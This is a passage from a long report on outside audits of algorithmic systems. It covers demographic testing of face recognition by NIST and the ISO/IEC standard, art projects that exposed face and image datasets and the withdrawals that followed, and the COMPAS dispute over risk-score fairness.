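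The Security Industry Association, a trade group, drew a more favourable conclusion from the 2019 report. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argued that face recognition worked far better across racial groups than the press had suggested, and that the most accurate products showed "undetectable" differences.

NIST did use that word, but only for false positives in database searches by algorithms from six developers: Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks. A search algorithm can use a whole database of faces to correct for differences between groups, while a verification algorithm has only two photographs. Still, the six results show that face recognition does not have to produce a large false positive gap, and the association could fairly say that some US agencies already bought from these suppliers.

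The association also pointed out that a large ratio between groups can describe a small risk. In one of its examples, the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. Whether 0.1% is small depends on the use. False matches would be rare at a door that admits two dozen employees, but a search through photographs of 10,000 other Black women would produce about ten.

Its most technical objection was that one leading algorithm had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia and 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia, although the association considered the two populations closely related. It suspected that wrong labels or different photographic conditions caused the gap. That may explain the Somali figures, but the high rates for West Africa and East Asia do not depend on the Somali data.

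The association's argument about policing has held up least well. It wrote that American police had used the technology for more than a decade without any example of a mistaken arrest. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood.

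Both sides can cite NIST's account of police searches. Detectives often use no threshold and ask for a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces. The software then returns 50 candidates for every search, whatever the suspect's race, and Grother and colleagues called differences in its false positive rate "immaterial" in this case. The association quoted that remark. But Grother and colleagues added that the result then depends on the person reviewing the candidates, and that the evidence showed people to be poor and inconsistent at the task. The Federation adds that software is often more accurate than its human reviewers, who may be unable to catch its mistakes in difficult cases.

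The 2019 tests also did not include pictures from surveillance video or the internet. In his 2026 talk, Grother showed that very low-resolution images can produce high similarity scores between strangers. An "undetectable" difference between demographic groups on well-lit mugshots is therefore weak evidence that the difference would be undetectable on blurred frames from a shop camera.

### From one report to a running table

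In 2019 Grother and colleagues observed that developers entered NIST's tests mainly to reduce their overall rate of missed matches. They planned to report results in a way that would also push developers towards equal false positive rates across demographic groups. That required a summary, because the 2019 report came with more than 1,200 pages of charts. In July 2022 NIST published a draft on summary measures, which Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* describes as mostly comparing the advantages and limits of different statistics.

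NIST publishes its running results in *FRTE Demographics*, named after the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, its current name for the vendor test. For each verification algorithm, NIST measures false matches in 50 groups defined by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It reports the best and worst rates, the ratio between them and several measures of their spread. Further columns compare women with men, people over 65 with young adults, and people born in East Africa, East Asia or South Asia with people born in Eastern Europe. A second table does the same for missed matches by region.

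Different measures of demographic disparity can give different results for the same algorithms. Suppose algorithm A makes 1, 1, 1 and 10 false matches per 100,000 comparisons in four groups, and algorithm B makes 1, 10, 10 and 10. The worst rate is ten times the best for both, but it is 3.1 times the average for A and only 1.3 times the average for B. B looks fairer by the second measure, although it has a high error rate for three groups instead of one. Sanon (2026) reports in *Certifying fairness in face recognition* that the testing company Fime and academic partners reached a similar conclusion, that no single measure is reliable.

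Equal error rates across groups are also a poor goal by themselves. Vemury and Howard (2022) pointed out in a talk, *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, that software which declares every pair of faces a match is perfectly fair, with a false match rate of 100% for everyone. Among 127 algorithms, they found nine that no other algorithm beat on both accuracy and equality. Choosing among the nine still meant a trade-off, because one missed 0.38% of true matches and another 0.22%, but the more accurate one did worse on a combined measure of how evenly false matches and missed matches fell across groups.

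Companies now compete on these results. In September 2022 Idemia announced that it had the fairest verification algorithm among the 100 most accurate, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised "Top Tier in Fairness" beside its accuracy rankings for searches of 12 million people. Such advertising is good evidence that the fairness measure has been taken up, because a company gains from it only if customers care about the measure. It is weaker evidence about the market as a whole, since companies with poor results have no reason to advertise them. According to Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026), the leading companies changed when NIST updated its verification results in September 2026, but the demographic disparities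 persisted.

### The international standard

Two international bodies that write technical standards, ISO and IEC, turned the practice into a common method in October 2024. ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), numbered 19795-10, covers fingerprints and other biometrics as well as faces. It requires testers to do the following:

- define the groups and establish reliably who belongs to each;
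- choose a threshold, and report how the operator manages it;
- calculate the difference or ratio between two groups, or a measure of spread for more than two;
- estimate the statistical uncertainty and the sample size needed;
- describe the test population and the intended use.

The ISO/IEC standard sets rules for measuring and reporting gaps between demographic groups but does not limit their size, so a supplier can follow it and still report a large gap. In 2019, Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had ever formally set such a limit for any use of biometrics. ISO/IEC lists procurement among the standard's applications, so a buyer could write a limit into a contract and use the standard to check it. By 2026, ISO had already marked the standard for revision.

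The standard draws more directly on earlier biometrics work than on the audits. NIST took the term "demographic differential" from an ISO/IEC technical report that was still in preparation in 2019, *A study of the differential impact of demographic factors* (2021). The report reviewed eight sources on faces, which concerned recognition rather than gender classification. Its introduction mentions a heated debate in the media and politics about automated decisions but does not attribute the start of that debate to any particular study.

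Patrick Grother, the lead author of NIST's 2019 report, also chaired the ISO/IEC biometrics subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 37, when it registered the new standard as a project in August 2020, and he signed the subcommittee's *SC 37 Business Plan 2020* (2020). Vemury and Howard, who worked on the standard, said it was needed because of new and proposed regulations in Europe, the United States, Australia and Britain. To test possible fairness measures, Howard's team copied error rates by hand from an annex to NIST's 2019 report because they had found no other convenient source. Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved* names Grother and an Idemia employee among the contributors to the standard, and Buolamwini among those who congratulated the editors.

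The audits therefore influenced the standard indirectly. They were one motive for the 2019 report, which supplied data for the standard, and they contributed to the public debate behind the regulations. The subcommittee's work on demographic effects had other origins, however, and would probably have continued without the audits.

### What changed in translation

*Gender Shades* sorted faces by skin type, while NIST sorted them by country of birth or recorded race. Grother and colleagues explained that NIST did not try to relate errors to skin tone because estimating it for so many photographs would itself require an algorithm, which might work better for some groups than for others. As a result, the 2019 data cannot show whether darker skin, facial structure, photography or gaps in the training data caused the differences. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists still considered it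 unclear whether comparing Black with white people or darker with lighter skin was more useful. The ISO standard allows both, since it includes skin lightness among its variables.

The change also added groups that the audit had missed. *Gender Shades* had no portraits from Asia or the Americas, and its division of faces into lighter and darker could have put Polish and Vietnamese people in the same group. NIST found some of its highest false positive rates among East Asians and American Indians.

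The ISO standard expressly excludes software that estimates gender, age or emotion, so a company could not use the standard to repeat Buolamwini and Gebru's test of gender classification.

A larger change was in the purpose of testing. Buolamwini had called for a moratorium on police adoption, whereas NIST assumes that someone will use the technology and measures how well it works. Raji and Fried (2021), in *About Face*, a survey of more than 100 face image collections, argue that this is typical of the field. They found that whoever pays for a benchmark strongly influences its tasks. The Department of Homeland Security funded data for NIST's vendor test, which included photographs from visa applications, and the US government had supported face recognition from the beginning as a tool for criminal investigation and surveillance. Raji co-wrote the 2019 audit, so she was not a neutral observer,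 but the funding and the source of the photographs are on record.

NIST's tests are narrow but can still be good. The photographs are secret, which makes it hard for companies to tune their software to them, and NIST staff test many competing products in the same way. Grother's 2026 slides state that the benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement decisions, but buyers may treat them as both. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in neighbourhoods where most residents were not white. Choosing an algorithm with equal error rates across demographic groups would not have changed where the company installed the cameras. Many false accusations followed, which the Federation blames on poor photographs and poor staff training as well as the software. Federal regulators banned Rite Aid from using the technology in its shops for five years.

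### British police

In Britain the argument has centred on live face recognition, in which police use cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Raji and Fried cite reports that 96% of identifications in eight London trials between 2016 and 2018 were wrong, and that a 2019 study put the figure for the Metropolitan Police's system at 81%.

A high share of wrong alerts is compatible with a low false positive rate. Suppose a camera scans 10,000 people, of whom two are on the watchlist, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will produce about ten false alerts and at most two correct ones, so at least 83% of the alerts will be wrong. Police and critics can therefore quote different figures that are both accurate. The false positive rate measures the risk to each passer-by, while an officer can use the share of wrong alerts to judge how far to trust an alert. If the false positive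 rate is higher for one group, its members will be stopped by mistake more often.

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced new rules in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). It promised to require rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. It also plans an independent watchdog, a legal code of practice for the police and a separate code for businesses such as shops. If a police force failed to comply, the watchdog could in extreme cases seek an injunction to stop it from using the technology.

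The announcement also described a new algorithm for searching images after an event as "highly accurate and without bias", citing independent tests. It did not give the error rates, threshold or sample size needed to judge the claim. Sample size matters especially when errors are rare. By a common statistical rule, a test that finds no false matches in 1,000 independent searches is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000. A small test could therefore find no difference between two groups even if one faced a much higher risk of false matches.

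The government attributed its plans to a public consultation, not to any audit, so the record shows only that they came after the audits. Unlike NIST's tests and the ISO standard, the proposals cover when the police may use face recognition as well as how accurate it must be. A new law would allow it only where officers had grounds to think wanted people might be present, and only if its use was proportionate. The government did not propose a moratorium of the kind Buolamwini had sought from Congress. It had already committed £11 million to tripling the number of vans that police in England and Wales use for live face recognition.

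## Art projects that exposed image datasets, and the withdrawals that followed, 2017–2025

The NIST tests and the ISO standard measure how well face recognition works, but they don't cover where developers got the faces they trained it on. Adam Harvey, an artist and researcher in Berlin, investigated that question with Jules LaPlace in MegaPixels, which they later relaunched as Exposing.ai and present as both art and research. The project examines face pictures collected "in the wild", which in this field means from websites or public cameras instead of from volunteers photographed in a studio.

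### How MegaPixels traced the photographs

Harvey and LaPlace traced the photographs in each dataset to their sources. Flickr, a photo-sharing website, assigns an ID number to each upload. If a dataset keeps those numbers, a researcher can match them to Flickr accounts without comparing faces. Harvey did this for the Munich Security Conference in *Transnational Flows of Face Recognition Image Training Data*. Starting from the US State Department's list of its social media accounts, he found 8,428 photographs from embassies and consulates in three datasets. Of these, 5,667 were in MegaFace, a University of Washington collection of about 4.7 million Flickr pictures.

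The same study counted more than 24 million photographs of about a million people in 30 public datasets. Over 15 million came from internet search engines, 5.8 million from Flickr, 2.5 million from the film website IMDb and nearly 500,000 from surveillance cameras. The collectors had not obtained explicit consent for any of the photographs.

To find out who used a dataset, Harvey and LaPlace looked up the papers that cited it in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and noted where the authors worked. They traced the embassy photographs to research projects in at least 42 countries, some linked to Google, Tencent and China's National University of Defense Technology.

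A citation suggests that a paper used a dataset but doesn't prove it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan read 276 papers that cited Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M or something derived from it, and found that 179 had used the data. For Duke MTMC, a Duke University dataset, the figure was 114 of 275. Citations are also weak evidence of what data a company uses in its products, since its researchers may publish work on datasets that its engineers never use, and the engineers may not publish anything about the ones they do.

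In January 2021 Harvey and LaPlace opened a search page where Flickr users could check whether face recognition datasets contained their photographs. The search used Flickr's records, so nobody had to submit a picture of their face. But Flickr supplied only about a quarter of the 24 million pictures in Harvey's count, and someone who appeared in a friend's photograph would have to know which account to search for.

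### Three withdrawals in 2019

The *Financial Times* reported on Harvey's findings in April 2019. On 6 June, Murgia (2019) reported in *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set* that three hosts had since taken datasets down.

| Dataset and host | Contents | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft | About 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, from the web | "The research challenge is over"; the employee who ran the site had left |
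| Duke MTMC, Duke University | Video from eight cameras on the campus in 2014 | None to the newspaper; a lead author later apologised for breaking research ethics rules |
| Brainwash, Stanford University | Footage of customers from a San Francisco café's live camera | An author of a study that used the data had asked for its removal |

Microsoft had published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 for academic use and described the people in it as celebrities. Harvey found that they included journalists and critics of surveillance, among them Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. The technology writer Adam Greenfield, also in the dataset, told the newspaper that he was "in no sense a public person". IBM, Alibaba, Nvidia, SenseTime and Megvii cited the dataset in papers. SenseTime and Megvii supplied officials in Xinjiang, where China was holding mostly Uighur Muslims in camps.

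Microsoft's explanation, that the research challenge was over, is hard to accept as the whole reason. Peng and colleagues point out that this is not a common reason to delete a challenge's data, and that Microsoft acted within days of critical press coverage. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, suggested to Murgia that the company's lawyers were worried about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which restricts the use of biometric data to identify people. Microsoft said it wasn't aware of any GDPR implications.

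There is better evidence that MegaPixels led Duke to withdraw its dataset. According to *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021), MegaPixels prompted the university to investigate. The university found that the researchers had departed from the terms set by its institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng and colleagues specify that the researchers had filmed outdoors and released the data without protections. The lead author apologised in the student newspaper. MegaPixels probably contributed to Microsoft's withdrawal too. Its role in Stanford's withdrawal is less certain, because nobody has said why the study's author requested it.

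Sources disagree on when the datasets were withdrawn. Peng and colleagues' paper dates the Microsoft and Duke withdrawals to April, while *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) dates Duke's to 2 June. On either date, the hosts could have been responding to the newspaper as well as to the project. Harvey supplied the evidence and the newspaper asked the hosts to answer for it, so their effects can't be separated.

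Some datasets stayed online after MegaPixels documented them. In June 2019 the Oxford Town Centre dataset was still available, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*. The University of Colorado's dataset of students was offline, but only temporarily, because the press coverage had exposed some of its metadata. MegaFace was available until 2020, when the University of Washington said that the MegaFace project had met its goals and that upkeep would be a burden. The university didn't mention a *New York Times* investigation from some months earlier, which had suggested that the dataset broke an Illinois law on biometric privacy.

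### ImageNet Roulette and the 600,000 images

ImageNet is a collection of 14 million labelled photographs that researchers at Princeton and Stanford presented in 2009. It became the main training material for computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. By November 2024, publications had cited the original ImageNet paper more than 76,000 times, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

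ImageNet's makers took their category names from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. They downloaded pictures for each name from search engines and paid online workers to confirm that the pictures matched the names. WordNet contains insults, and the team's filter caught only those labeled offensive in WordNet. Of the nearly 22,000 categories, 2,832 described people.

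The artist Trevor Paglen and the AI researcher Kate Crawford trained a program on ImageNet's person categories and put it online in 2019 as ImageNet Roulette. The program labelled photographs that visitors uploaded. It labelled an editor at *The Verge* a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant", and people of colour reported that it labelled them with racist slurs. In September the site went viral, and Paglen and Crawford opened *Training Humans*, an exhibition of training images, at the Fondazione Prada's Osservatorio in Milan.

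Five days after the opening, ImageNet announced that it would remove 600,040 pictures, about half of those in its person categories. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, reported the removal as following the artwork, under a headline saying that an art project had revealed the database's racist bias. She noted that ImageNet's statement didn't mention the project. Paglen and Crawford said ImageNet Roulette had "achieved its aims" and took it offline at the end of the month.

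ImageNet's statement, *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), gives an earlier start date of 1 September 2018, when the team began reviewing the person categories with a government grant. The team stopped downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and submitted a paper on the review to a conference in August. The statement says that the team "initiated, conceptualized, and executed" the work alone. ImageNet had an interest in giving this account, but anyone who had tried to download the full dataset since January could confirm that it was unavailable.

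ImageNet Roulette did not start the review or stop the downloads. Paglen and Crawford said they had spent two years preparing the exhibition, so their research may have begun before the review did, but there is no record that ImageNet's team knew of their work in 2018. The team cited *Gender Shades*, though it wrongly described the study as a test of face recognition. Its link to that outside audit is better documented than any link to ImageNet Roulette.

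ImageNet Roulette may have affected when the ImageNet team publicized its findings. The team described them to the public while its paper was still under review, and the exhibition had opened earlier that week. The project also introduced the labels to people outside the field, few of whom had reason to read a list of 2,832 categories, by letting anyone upload a selfie and see how it was labeled.

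The site was weaker evidence about AI products than Buolamwini's work, because she had filmed commercial systems, whereas Paglen and Crawford built their own program from ImageNet's data. It showed what a developer could produce from the person categories, but not that anyone sold such a program. Most research with ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which described people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

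The ImageNet team posted the cleaned dataset in March 2021, a year and a half after the announcement (ImageNet, 2021). It had removed categories that were offensive or that a picture can't show, such as "philanthropist". In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) counted only 158 remaining person categories and found that 25,593 pictures from removed categories were still in the dataset under other labels. Some "cover girl" pictures, for example, were now labelled "G-string". The remaining categories included "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking.

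Crawford was judging the repair of a dataset she had attacked, but the counts are specific enough for others to check. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models from a popular online library, all trained on ImageNet's full set of categories. Only one used the cleaned version, although developers had trained 20 of the models since its release. Of the rest, 24 used the 2011 original, two used a community version, and 38 used copies held by Google or Microsoft.

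### The faces in the gallery

Michael Lyons, a researcher at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, accused Paglen and Crawford of doing what they criticised. In 1996 he and two colleagues had photographed Japanese women posing facial expressions for a dataset known as JAFFE. The women had agreed to its use in non-commercial scientific research. *Training Humans* showed their faces in a gallery that sold tickets and a catalogue, and a related show appeared at Maxim's restaurant in Paris during a fashion event.

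*Excavating "Excavating AI"* (Lyons, 2020) reports that visitors then posted the faces on social media, and that a photograph showing one of the women went on sale at Getty Images. She was "shocked and dismayed" when Lyons told her. He persuaded the agency to withdraw the picture after several days, but could not track down the rest. Another woman's face had been the icon of the artists' website for more than 11 months, so it appeared whenever someone shared their essay.

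Crawford had said in an interview that people who recognised themselves in the exhibition could have their pictures removed. Lyons answered that people must consent before their pictures are shown. The Fondazione Prada told him that the exhibitions counted as non-commercial scientific research, but that description fits poorly with the one held at a fashion party at Maxim's. Lyons also objected that JAFFE was made for psychology experiments and not, as the essay claimed, to train machines. He returned to these errors in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021).

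Lyons has a stake in JAFFE's reputation, and his complaint doesn't affect the findings about ImageNet, but he is right about consent. The women had agreed to limited use, and the artists went beyond it. The exhibition also worsened the harm in a way a written critique would not have, because a public display encourages people to photograph it.

### Tiny Images

In *Large image datasets* (2020), Vinay Prabhu, a scientist at a privacy company, and Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in Dublin, audited ImageNet's 1,000-category subset and another dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images. They used programs to estimate the age and sex of each person in the ImageNet pictures and to flag nudity, then checked the flagged categories by hand. They found pictures taken up women's skirts and on beaches without consent, and could identify some of the women by name with a commercial face search engine. They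 told ImageNet's team where the pictures were but didn't publish the locations, to avoid sending more people to look.

The finding mattered because ImageNet's team had left this subset online when it stopped the other downloads. The subset had looked nearly free of people because few of its categories were for people. But Luccioni and Crawford report that the team later found 562,626 faces in the subset's 1.4 million pictures, most of them in categories for objects or animals. The team used Amazon's Rekognition to find the faces, then had people check the results.

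Tiny Images came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University. In 2006 its creators began using a program to collect pictures from search engines for every noun in WordNet, without checking the words. They collected 79.3 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. Prabhu and Birhane counted the pictures under offensive labels. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 were labeled with the N-word.

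The Register alerted the dataset's creators to the audit, and they removed the data on 29 June, according to its article *MIT apologizes, permanently pulls offline huge dataset* (2020). They apologised in a public letter, explained that the pictures were too small for people to find all the offensive ones, and asked researchers to delete their copies.

In this case, it is fair to say that the audit caused the withdrawal. The letter acknowledged the labels that the audit had exposed, the creators acted within days of hearing about it, and nobody had audited the dataset in the previous 14 years. The press seems to have mattered too, judging by what happened with a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent. The same paper reported at least 315 unsuitable categories in that dataset, but it remained in circulation, according to Luccioni, Corry and colleagues.

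In her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), Birhane claims more for the audit, writing that it inspired PASS, a new dataset without any people, and ImageNet's project to blur faces. But ImageNet's team had already listed face blurring among its current work in October 2019, eight months before the audit appeared. The audit can't have been the origin of that project, though it may have given the team another reason to finish it.

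### What survived withdrawal

"You can't make a data set disappear," Harvey told the *Financial Times* in June 2019. People had already downloaded MS-Celeb-1M, and less than two months after Microsoft removed it, someone uploaded it to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data. The copies no longer came with Microsoft's licence, which had limited the data to non-commercial research.

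Peng and colleagues measured how much use continued by sampling about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives. Among the sampled papers published in 2020, after the withdrawals, 54 used MS-Celeb-1M data and 73 used Duke MTMC data, which suggests roughly 270 and 365 papers in all. These figures show that research with the datasets continued after the withdrawals, but they don't show how much there would have been otherwise.

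Much of this use involved derived datasets, which other researchers make by cropping, cleaning or relabelling the original. In an earlier post on Princeton's technology policy blog, Peng and colleagues counted at least 135 papers that had used Duke data since the takedown, at least 116 of which relied on a derived version. The Duke team had filmed pedestrians to study how software could follow people from one camera to the next. The most popular derivative contained cropped images of each person for training programs to recognise the same individual again, which has obvious uses in surveillance. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original videos anywhere, but the derivative was still free to download.

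A trained model is even harder to recall, because developers can use it without having the photographs. Peng and colleagues found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Eighteen had licences that allowed commercial use. A later search, described in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), found only four projects using the dataset in December 2022. The two searches used different methods, so the drop from 21 to four may not be real.

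One experiment suggests that a face recognition model identifies people more accurately if their photos were in its training data. In *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, Dulhanty and Wong (2020) tested a copy of ArcFace, a leading free face recognition model, that other researchers had trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. They searched for 1,000 people who were in the training data and 1,000 who were not, each among a million other faces. The model ranked the right person first in 79.7% of searches for people in the training data and 75.7% of searches for the others. The gap was 6.8 percentage points for women and 1.2 for men.

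A person in the dataset may therefore be slightly easier to identify, even in new photographs. But the two groups were not random. The people Microsoft included may also have clearer pictures online, which would account for some of the gap. Dulhanty and Wong's paper is a defensible example of continued use. They knew that Microsoft had withdrawn the data, and explained that they needed a realistic model to study the privacy risk.

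Researchers could also have used the data without knowing its status. Microsoft never said on its page that it had withdrawn the dataset, or why. The Tiny Images letter was explicit, but Luccioni, Corry and colleagues found that Tiny Images also continued to circulate widely. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard teaching and test sets drawn from it, stayed in use too. A clear notice gives a conscientious researcher a reason to stop, but it can't reach people who know the data only through a derivative with a different name.

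Deleting datasets also makes auditing harder. Crawford and Paglen warned in 2019 that if datasets disappear, nobody can study the systems trained on them. Birhane, Prabhu and a colleague took a similar view in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). They found pornography and racist stereotypes in LAION-400M, a dataset for generative AI, but argued for a stricter licence instead of withdrawal.

### From withdrawals to rules

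Some reforms that people associate with these scandals predate them. In March 2018, more than a year before Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, *Datasheets for Datasets* proposed that every dataset come with a document recording why and how its creators made it, what it contains and which uses suit it. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and Crawford both worked on the proposal. The withdrawals gave researchers another argument for documentation.

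Conferences have more power than individual critics because researchers need them to publish. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and by late 2021 it had ethics guidelines on dataset use and a separate track for dataset papers. Peng and colleagues used the Duke and Microsoft cases to argue that conferences should also make authors name their datasets, justify the choice and check for withdrawals. This documents a link from MegaPixels to a proposal for conferences, but it doesn't show that MegaPixels led NeurIPS to write the rules it already had. In 2024 Luccioni and Crawford named the NeurIPS code of ethics as one route to better practice, but still saw an urgent need for clear guidance on pictures of people.

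The link is strongest for procedures to retire a dataset. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues built theirs on six cases, including MS-Celeb-1M, Duke MTMC, ImageNet and Tiny Images, and credited MegaPixels and the artists' essay among the critiques behind them. Crawford was again a co-author, and she also worked for Microsoft Research, whose parent company comes out of the comparison badly. Under their proposal, a dataset's creators would:

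- publish a report giving the reasons, the risks and a timetable;
- let affected users appeal;
- say what should happen to copies and derived versions;
- keep a permanent identifier and a public record after the data itself has gone.

A central directory would list retired datasets, and conferences would check submissions against it. Peng and colleagues examined how 38 datasets were managed and found that none had a permanent identifier, so even a careful reviewer could struggle to tell which version a paper had used.

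Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that websites hosting datasets keep such reports, and observes that withdrawn data still appears in peer-reviewed papers. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) extends the procedure to benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare AI systems. It would also let government agencies and public-interest groups retire a benchmark if its creators refuse to or have abandoned it, which would give outside auditors a formal role that Harvey and Birhane never had. These are still proposals, and people who write about datasets have taken them up more than people who use them.

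The European Union went further by making some collection illegal. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or surveillance footage. The most obvious target is Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped more than three billion photographs and offered face searches to police forces. The ban came after the art projects, but the Act doesn't mention MegaPixels or any of the withdrawn datasets, so the ban can't safely be attributed to them.

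The ban also might not cover the withdrawn datasets. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed solely for scientific research, which is how the universities described their work. Microsoft built MS-Celeb-1M by scraping pictures of people on a list of names, so it could argue that the scraping was targeted.

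## Outside audits of scoring systems and platforms: disputes, blocked access and concessions, 2016–2025

Harvey could trace face datasets because their makers had put them online. Risk scores, social media feeds and pay calculations are harder to audit from outside because their owners keep the records of what happened to each person. Auditors have obtained such records through public records laws, volunteers' browsers and people's legal right to their own data. Some owners disputed the results, some cut off access and a few conceded.

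### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

COMPAS software scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret. In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters worked without the algorithm's formula. They used Florida's public records law to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County from 2013 and 2014, and kept only the pretrial scores. They then matched names and birth dates to court and jail records to see who had reoffended, which they defined as a new arrest within two years. They counted any score above 4 as higher risk.

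| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: higher-risk scores among those who did not reoffend | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate: low-risk scores among those who reoffended | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of people with higher-risk scores who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

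Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of bias and accused the reporters of ignoring the different base rates of reoffending among Black and white defendants. The company relied on the fact that a higher-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, a property statisticians call predictive parity. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, defended COMPAS with a related test, calibration, under which people with the same score should reoffend at the same rate whatever their race.

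Both sides could be right about the numbers. Suppose software scores two groups of 1,000 people each, which differ only in the share who go on to reoffend. In each group, 60% of those who reoffend had received higher-risk scores, and 60% of the people with higher-risk scores reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, people with higher-risk scores | 300 | 240 |
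| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| Of these, people with higher-risk scores | 200 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 26.7% |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general formula:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, *p* is the base rate, and PPV is the share of people with higher-risk scores who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, at least one of their error rates must differ. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and the formula splits that ratio into three factors that multiply together. The largest, 1.63, came from the difference in base rates. Another 1.38 came from the fact that a higher share of Black reoffenders had received higher-risk scores. PPV was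 slightly higher for Black defendants, which lowered the ratio by multiplying it by 0.85.

Chouldechova argued that the measure a court should care about depends on what the score leads to. If everyone with a higher-risk score received an extra year in jail, then among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve an average of 5.4 extra months and white defendants 2.8. If the score led to treatment instead, a false positive might do little harm. The base rates are also open to dispute because they count arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a defence based on those rates carries that bias into the assessment.

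Later work corrected the audit without overturning it. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters had kept some reoffenders whom their two-year cutoff should have excluded, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affected the false positive rates but had more effect on positive predictive value, the measure Northpointe preferred. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reprocessed the Broward County scores so that they stayed calibrated while the high and low labels had equal error rates across groups. This is compatible with Chouldechova's result, because calibrated scores don't guarantee predictive parity once a cutoff turns them into two labels, and a court that used the new scores would have to give up that parity.

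In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) blame disputes like the one over COMPAS largely on auditors' poor access to data. Access to the COMPAS formula might have answered some questions, but it would not have ended that dispute. Northpointe reanalysed ProPublica's data and still disagreed, because the two defined a fair score differently.

### What changed in court

Less than two months after ProPublica's report, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis argued that a judge had violated his rights by considering a score whose calculation he couldn't check. The court rejected the argument, holding that he could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records behind the score. It allowed judges to use COMPAS alongside other evidence, but Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote, in a passage that ProPublica quoted, that the court did so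 "by circumscribing its use."

The court ordered that any pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS score must carry four cautions:

- Northpointe keeps the method secret;
- nobody had completed a study of the tool's accuracy on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies had asked whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

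The court cited ProPublica's false positive and false negative findings, so the audit contributed to the caution about minority offenders. But Loomis's case was already under way, and the court also cited an earlier study and a law review article on the same concern. It said it could not judge the studies' reliability. The cautions give judges a reason to doubt the score without giving them a way to work out how much to discount it.

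Wisconsin continued to use COMPAS. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025) counts 29,181 assessments between July 2024 and June 2025 and describes how staff use them to choose programmes and levels of supervision. The state spent about $1.16 million on the software that year.

### The Facebook and Instagram audits

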